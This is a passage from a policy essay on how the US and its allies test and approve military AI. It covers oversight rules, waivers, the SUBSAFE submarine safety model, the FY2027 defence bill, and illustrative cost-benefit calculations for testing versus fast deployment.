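America's allies publish more about their rules, but little about whether anyone follows them. Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It requires "appropriate human oversight", which is about as flexible as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". It builds on five principles from 2022, under which AI should put people first, have someone clearly responsible for it, be understandable, limit bias and harm, and be reliable.

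Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how its projects apply the rules. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people, and the riskiest can go to ministers. As under the American safety standard, having to sign off on a project gives a senior person a reason to ask for test results. But a minister may also be the person who most wants the system delivered.

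NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability (people can detect and stop unintended behaviour) and the reduction of bias. NATO can apply these to systems it buys for itself, but it doesn't approve its members' weapons. In 2022 it set up a board to turn the principles into a certification standard, which it hoped to finish by the end of 2023. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO was still calling for an alliance-wide system of testing.

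Neither Britain nor NATO seems to have published anything like GAO's survey of ten American projects, so outsiders can't tell how often an official has delayed or rejected a system under these rules. Australia adopted a policy in March 2026 that requires military AI to be lawful, follow a set of values and have controls in proportion to its risks. An analysis cited by The Cove found that the policy gave little detail on how to put this into practice.

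### When allies share a system

Allies' rules matter most when several countries use the same software. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. A member with stricter rules could insist on its own tests, which might delay everyone or catch something the Americans missed.

Which of these happens depends largely on when the ally tests. In the base example, the first round of tests lowers the expected loss from 20 to 5. A second, equally good round would cut it by another three quarters, or 3.75. If the ally starts only after the Americans have finished, the second round isn't worthwhile, because it adds three months of delay and a loss of 12. If both countries test at the same time, there is no added delay, and the second round is worthwhile if it costs less than 3.75 to run. This assumes that the two teams make unrelated mistakes, so the ally should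 bring its own data rather than repeat the American tests.

An ally may also use the software in different conditions. A program that the Americans tested in a desert could do badly in a Baltic forest, and the ally's own tests would then be worth much more than 3.75.

Model updates make it harder for allies to share AI. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, the Pentagon may replace a model before an ally has finished testing the last one, and an ally that keeps the older version will be using a different model from the Pentagon. The Cove's article raises the question of whether Australia should repeat its legal review whenever a supplier changes the model. That would be careful, but Australian lawyers could always be behind.

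In practice, according to the article, Australian commanders work to whatever standard their partner has built into the tool. The article suggests some quicker checks. Staff could tag any recommendation that comes from a partner's software or a recently updated model. The tag wouldn't stop a strike, but it would require better records and could trigger a review afterwards. A second officer could also be required to approve the riskier recommendations, and a lawyer could ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". These checks take seconds or minutes rather than months, so they shouldn't slow a shared system much. They would catch some wrong targets, but a commander couldn't use them to work out how often the software is wrong.

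### Judging a rival from outside

Wang and colleagues suggest tracking the PLA's exercises, new drones, contracts and transfers of staff to civilian AI projects. These and other clues are useful, but none shows the results of a test.

| Clue | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Captured drones | Whether an operator could step in after launch | How the makers tested the drone |
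| Purchase requests | What the buyer wants, how soon and sometimes how accurate | Whether the product met the standard |
| Military journals | Which faults worry experts | Whether their leaders listen |
| Exercises | Which systems units are practising with | How often those systems failed |
| Official statements | What a government wants others to believe | What its forces do |

Outsiders also see careless deployment more easily than careful testing. A drone that kills civilians may make the news, but few outsiders hear about one that fails a trial and is never deployed. A Chinese analyst studying the United States would have the same difficulty. If he read that "speed wins" in Hegseth's strategy and found that DOT&E had taken its annual reports off its website, he might well conclude that Americans skip their tests.

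Even a rival's successes can mislead. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College article, uses about 2,800 recorded Lancet strikes to argue that designing for quick deployment makes weapons more lethal. But a count based on public evidence will miss many failures, since an army has little reason to publish video of its drone hitting debris. The count also can't show how the Lancet would have performed if Russia had tested it for another three months.

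A wrong guess about a rival can change the decision to test. Let *q* be the probability that the rival skips its tests. Suppose that a month of delay costs 4 if the rival tests and 6 if it doesn't, because it then gets its weapons sooner. The expected cost of a month's delay is

***D* = 4 + 2*q***

In the base example, three months of testing is worthwhile if *D* is below 5, which happens when *q* is below 0.5. If the evidence supports a *q* of 0.3, the loss from delay is 3 × 4.6 = 13.8. The tests are worth 15, so they should go ahead. An official who assumes that *q* is 0.8 will calculate a loss of 3 × 5.6 = 16.8 and cancel them.

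That mistake loses only 1.2 on average, but officials would repeat it with every similar system, and a rival that noticed might start skipping its own tests, as in the race model. If the official makes the opposite mistake and assumes *q* is 0.3 when it is really 0.8, testing loses 1.8.

Better intelligence could narrow the range. In Memorandum 11, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI, including how other countries use and govern it. But it asked for information about threats to the United States, and analysts who take that literally will report a Chinese drone that skipped its trials but may not mention one that the PLA held back for another year of testing.

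## Which rules make caution hold when speed is wanted

Officials who overestimate a rival can cancel a test only if the rules let them. Some American testing rules are laws, which only Congress can change. A senior official can waive other rules by signing a document. Many of the rules are in department manuals and memos, which the secretary can rewrite at will.

### What the operational test office can block

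Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it didn't trust what the services told it about their own weapons. The services were testing equipment they had already promised to buy, and the results reached Congress through the officials who were asking for the money. The Pentagon opposed the new office, and the director's job stayed empty until 1985.

One of its first cases was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun whose computer picked out and ranked targets. At a demonstration in 1982, the gun reportedly swung towards the stand where officers were watching. It did badly in operational tests in 1985, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

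The director has two main powers over a major weapons programme. Operational testing can't start until the director approves the plan, and the programme can't move from low-rate to full-rate production until the director has reported to the secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works in combat. But the director can't stop the secretary from buying a weapon that doesn't work, though Congress will have the same report when it votes on the money.

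Even the limit on production is looser than it sounds. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 only in March 2024, about five years late, mainly because a simulator needed for the operational tests wasn't ready. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft under low-rate production.

Software has no production rate, so this limit hardly applies to it. The Pentagon can give a chatbot to three million people without manufacturing anything. Since 2019 the law has also exempted software projects on a special fast route from being treated as major programmes, unless the secretary decides otherwise. In March 2025 Hegseth made that the preferred route for software. The strongest legal protection for testing therefore does not cover most of the AI that the Pentagon is adopting fastest.

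### Laws, waivers and memos

| Rule | Source | Who can set it aside | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing before full production of a major weapon | Law | Congress | Change the law |
| Live-fire testing | Law | The Secretary of Defense | Certify to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |
| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary | Cite an urgent military need; the Pentagon must then notify Congress |
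| Separate data sets for testing AI | Department manual | The Barrier Removal Board | No known duty to tell Congress |

A secretary can quickly change the weakest kind of rule. Hegseth replaced his new guidance on counter-drone weapons with a "corrected copy" within weeks, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

A rule can protect testing without forbidding waivers if it makes them some trouble for officials to issue. In the base example, three months of testing is worth 15. Officials who wrongly assume that a rival skips its tests put the harm from delay at 16.8, so they think they gain 1.8 by cancelling. If they count the trouble of explaining the decision to Congress as 2, they will let the test go ahead. In the wartime example, the harm from delay really is 18, so cancelling gains 3 and they will still waive the test.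 A small burden therefore stops the doubtful waivers and allows the urgent ones, while a very large one would stop both.

### SUBSAFE

The Navy's submarine safety programme has a much better record than any of these rules. The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank off New England in April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst in the engine room and that the spray had shut down the reactor. The crew then couldn't force enough air into the ballast tanks to surface, probably because ice had blocked the air lines.

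The shipyard had already used ultrasound to check 145 of Thresher's roughly 3,000 brazed joints and found that about 14% were below standard. It didn't check the rest. If the unchecked joints were no better, the submarine went to sea with about 400 weak ones.

The Navy started SUBSAFE that December. It covers only the parts that keep water out or let a flooding submarine surface. The builder must have records proving that each part's design, material, workmanship and tests meet the standard. The programme manager, who has to worry about cost and schedule, may choose only among options that a separate technical authority has approved. The manager can ask that authority for an exception but can't grant one. A third group, independent of both, audits the work.

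Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan gave Congress SUBSAFE's results in 2003. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. Since then it had lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. Scorpion wasn't SUBSAFE-certified because the Navy had postponed its full overhaul to keep it at sea, though Sullivan said the programme probably wouldn't have prevented the loss. The Navy still hasn't lost a certified submarine.

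At the old rate, the US Navy would have lost about 21 submarines in the 63 years since Thresher sank. SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of the difference, since several of the 16 submarines lost earlier were primitive boats from the 1910s and 1920s, and submarines would have become safer anyway. But the Soviet and Russian navy kept losing submarines even though it also had modern boats.

SUBSAFE works largely because the person who suffers from a delay has no authority to accept the risk. That could make the technical authority too cautious, since it gets little credit for a submarine that sails on time. The Navy limits this problem by keeping the programme narrow. Delay also matters less for a submarine that will serve for more than 30 years.

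The programme still depends on honest records. For about three decades, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma faked test results for at least 240 batches of steel that went into submarine hulls. She thought one of the tests, at −73°C, was pointless. The Navy's auditors didn't catch her. A colleague training to replace her noticed the odd results in 2017.

### What doesn't carry over to software

An AI model is harder to certify than a submarine. A certified hull changes little until somebody cuts into it, and the Navy then inspects the work. A new version of a language model can change every answer at once, and suppliers often release new versions faster than testers could certify them. Engineers also can't mark off the dangerous parts of a neural network, as the Navy did with pipes and valves. Unlike water pressure, an enemy will look for weak points, such as inputs that fool a model.

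Parts of SUBSAFE could still work if the military applied them to the equipment around the model, which changes less often. For example, a drone could have a separate, simple program that stops it firing outside a set area, whatever its AI recommends. Suppose this limiter prevents 60% of the loss from a flaw in the model. *L* then falls from 100 to 40, and the expected loss from fielding an untested update falls from 20 to 8. Testing every update for three months would avoid a loss of only 6 and cause a loss of 12, so the deployer can reasonably accept updates faster. An independent authority could spend a year on the limiter, because the same limiter would work with many versions of the model.

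This suits weapons better than chatbots. No simple program can tell whether an intelligence summary has left out the most important point.

### Directive 3000.09 and its waivers

Congress has begun to make waivers for autonomous weapons more burdensome. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver under the directive. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The requirement also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid it by renaming the policy.

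Because the notice comes after the decision, troops could use the weapon for a month before Congress hears of it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon doesn't have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than estimated. The annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons that Congress required a year earlier, which run until 2029, may not reveal old waivers that are still in force.

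The Pentagon could also avoid the need for waivers by removing the directive's review requirements. ARI, an advocacy group, complains in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the directive "can be rewritten anytime", with no vote in Congress. But under an earlier defence act, Congress does get a briefing within 30 days of any change.

In Memorandum 11, the White House ordered a revision of the January 2023 text by 3 September 2026 and a further review every year. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December, and it is unclear whether it has issued one privately. The public can't tell whether the review rules have become stricter or looser, and the 2023 text remains the only guide.

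A revision could loosen the review without mentioning it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, and may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a swarm of drones sent after a formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it isn't clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. If the Pentagon decides they may, it could treat more weapons as semi-autonomous and field them without senior approval.

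### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could prevent this by putting the directive's requirements into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would do so. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would make the existing review a legal requirement and also require a way for people to intervene, a fail-safe, and records of how a system chose its targets. DOT&E would have to make sure the systems work against an enemy who adapts. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, which follows a bill by two Democrats and borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's bill on human judgment, *S. 4682* (2026).

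The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, so it wasn't trying to keep the technology out of war. Basumallik and colleagues note that its draft didn't address the directive's waiver, so it is uncertain whether a deputy secretary could still skip the review.

The House draft was less detailed about weapons but went further on decision support. It would require rules for software that helps with planning, developing targets or recommending attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would close a large gap, because Directive 3000.09 appears not to cover such software when it is used in a headquarters. The House draft would also make the Pentagon identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks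 and Chappell, 2026) welcomed the moves in Congress but found that important gaps in protecting civilians remained.

None of this was law by 8 December 2026. That day the House Armed Services Committee released a final text of the bill, and the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day. But the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation, including money to keep the government open (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

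The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has several sections on testing. Section 212 deals with DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, which the office had taken off its website by the end of July, according to the lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth. Section 217 concerns regional test hubs and a central register of test sites. According to the House Armed Services Committee, the register in its earlier version would include university and commercial sites that the services could use. That could shorten testing if programmes are waiting for a test range. Section 218 amends the rules for an "alternative" test route, which could make testing quicker or merely less thorough.

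The bill's titles on procurement and research don't contain the Senate's framework for autonomous weapons, so any part of it that survived must be in a later title.

Existing law shows that Congress can require AI tests and still get them late. Under last year's act, a Pentagon team must write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess the major systems by January 2028, two years after the act passed. A supplier that releases a new model every two months will have released about a dozen in those two years. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a targeting program used by 20 analysts.

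### Staged fielding

A deployer can give a system to a few units while it keeps testing, and withdraw the system if something goes wrong. The table applies this to the base example, assuming that the loss and the cost of delay are both proportional to the number of units.

| Plan | Cost of delay | Expected loss from flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field everywhere now | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Test first | 12 | 5 | 17 |
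| Field to a tenth of units now and the rest after testing | 10.8 | 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 | 17.3 |
| The same, if early users' experience raises the share caught to 85% | 10.8 | 2 + 2.7 = 4.7 | 15.5 |

Staging on its own is slightly worse than testing first. It becomes the best plan if the testers learn enough from the early users to raise the share caught from 75% to 77%. If the army can also withdraw the system in time to prevent half of the early units' losses, the total in the last row falls to 14.5.

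The assumption that losses are proportional to the number of units using a system is wrong for some weapons. One battery can shoot down an airliner, so giving an air-defence system to only a tenth of batteries may not limit the damage to a tenth. Commanders may also choose their best-trained units for the trial, and then learn little from it about the others.

Withdrawing an AI program can also be hard. When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, it gave its offices 180 days to do so. A unit that has retrained its staff around a new program, and no longer has the old one, will resist giving up the new one. The deployer should therefore decide before the trial which failures would end the trial, and keep the old program ready.

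### Incident reports

The Senate committee's draft would create a store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such reports raise *u*, the share of the loss from flaws that users avoid by noticing them early. If *u* rises from zero to 0.3, the expected loss from fielding at once falls from 20 to 14. The expected loss from testing first would then be higher, at 15.5 (12 from delay and 3.5 from remaining flaws).

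Good reporting can make it sensible to skip a long test. People who want speed have the strongest reason to demand good reporting, because their case relies on learning from use.

The usual objection to a reporting rule is that people will file reports to satisfy it and nobody will read them. If 1% of GenAI.mil's 2 million weekly users each reported one problem a week, someone would have to sort through 20,000 reports every week. A rule that covered only serious failures would reduce that number, but users would have to judge which failures are serious.

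Underreporting is probably worse. A unit that reports 30 failures looks more careless than one that reports three, even if it is only more honest. Civil aviation reduced this problem in the 1970s by having pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes their names, rather than to the regulator that could punish them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The military could do the same for software errors, although it couldn't promise immunity to someone who broke the law of war. Specialists would still have to recheck a random sample of the system's output for errors that users never notice.

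### Supplier warranties

A warranty changes who pays for a flaw. In the earlier example of a contractor's drone, the firm would skip the tests if it had to pay only $10 million for repairs, but would run them if a warranty also made it pay for the military's $30 million of losses.

The firm would charge for the warranty, since it would spend $5 million on testing and an expected $2 million on the flaws that remain (0.05 × $40 million). Without tests, the firm and the military together lose an expected $8 million, so the government could cover the $7 million through a higher price and still be $1 million better off. Because the warranty is a promise to the government, it would work even where the contractor defence protects the firm from victims' lawsuits.

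The United States tried something like this in the mid-1980s, when Congress required warranties on major weapons. Congress's auditors reported in 1996 that the government was getting back about $1 for every $19 it paid for them, and Congress repealed the requirement the next year. The payout may have been low because warranties made firms more careful, or because the warranties were badly written or nobody made claims.

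Warranty claims would be harder with AI, because the supplier of a targeting model could blame the army's old data, its operators or an unforeseen enemy trick. A small drone firm might go bankrupt before paying $40 million, and a rule that only rich firms can satisfy would reduce competition. Warranties seem most useful for narrow promises that testers can check, such as a maximum error rate on an agreed set of images, with a refund if a later version does worse.

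### Protected test budgets

Money for testers raises *r*, the share of the risk that tests remove, and reduces *T*, the time they take. In the base example, a three-month test is worthwhile while delay costs less than 5 a month. That limit rises to 7.5 if more staff and test ranges cut the time to two months, and to 15 if automation cuts it to one month. A one-month test would therefore be worth running even in the wartime case, when delay costs 6 a month. It could also be much less thorough, as long as it removed more than 30% of the risk.

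That makes faster testing the easiest kind of caution to defend when leaders want speed. But the Pentagon's latest budget request cut DOT&E's money by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. New duties in the defence bill can't make up for the cut because, as Smith notes, such bills set policy and don't provide funds. Congress would have to protect the money in a separate spending law, for example by setting a minimum for DOT&E or reserving a fixed share of each programme's budget for testing.

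A fixed share would be too much for some systems and too little for others, and a programme manager who has to spend it might buy tests that the system is sure to pass. DOT&E could reduce that risk by choosing the tests itself. More money also wouldn't make anyone act on the results, as the Army's handling of Patriot showed. Congress could require an official who fields a system despite a failed test to explain why in writing, as it now does for waivers of the autonomous weapons directive.
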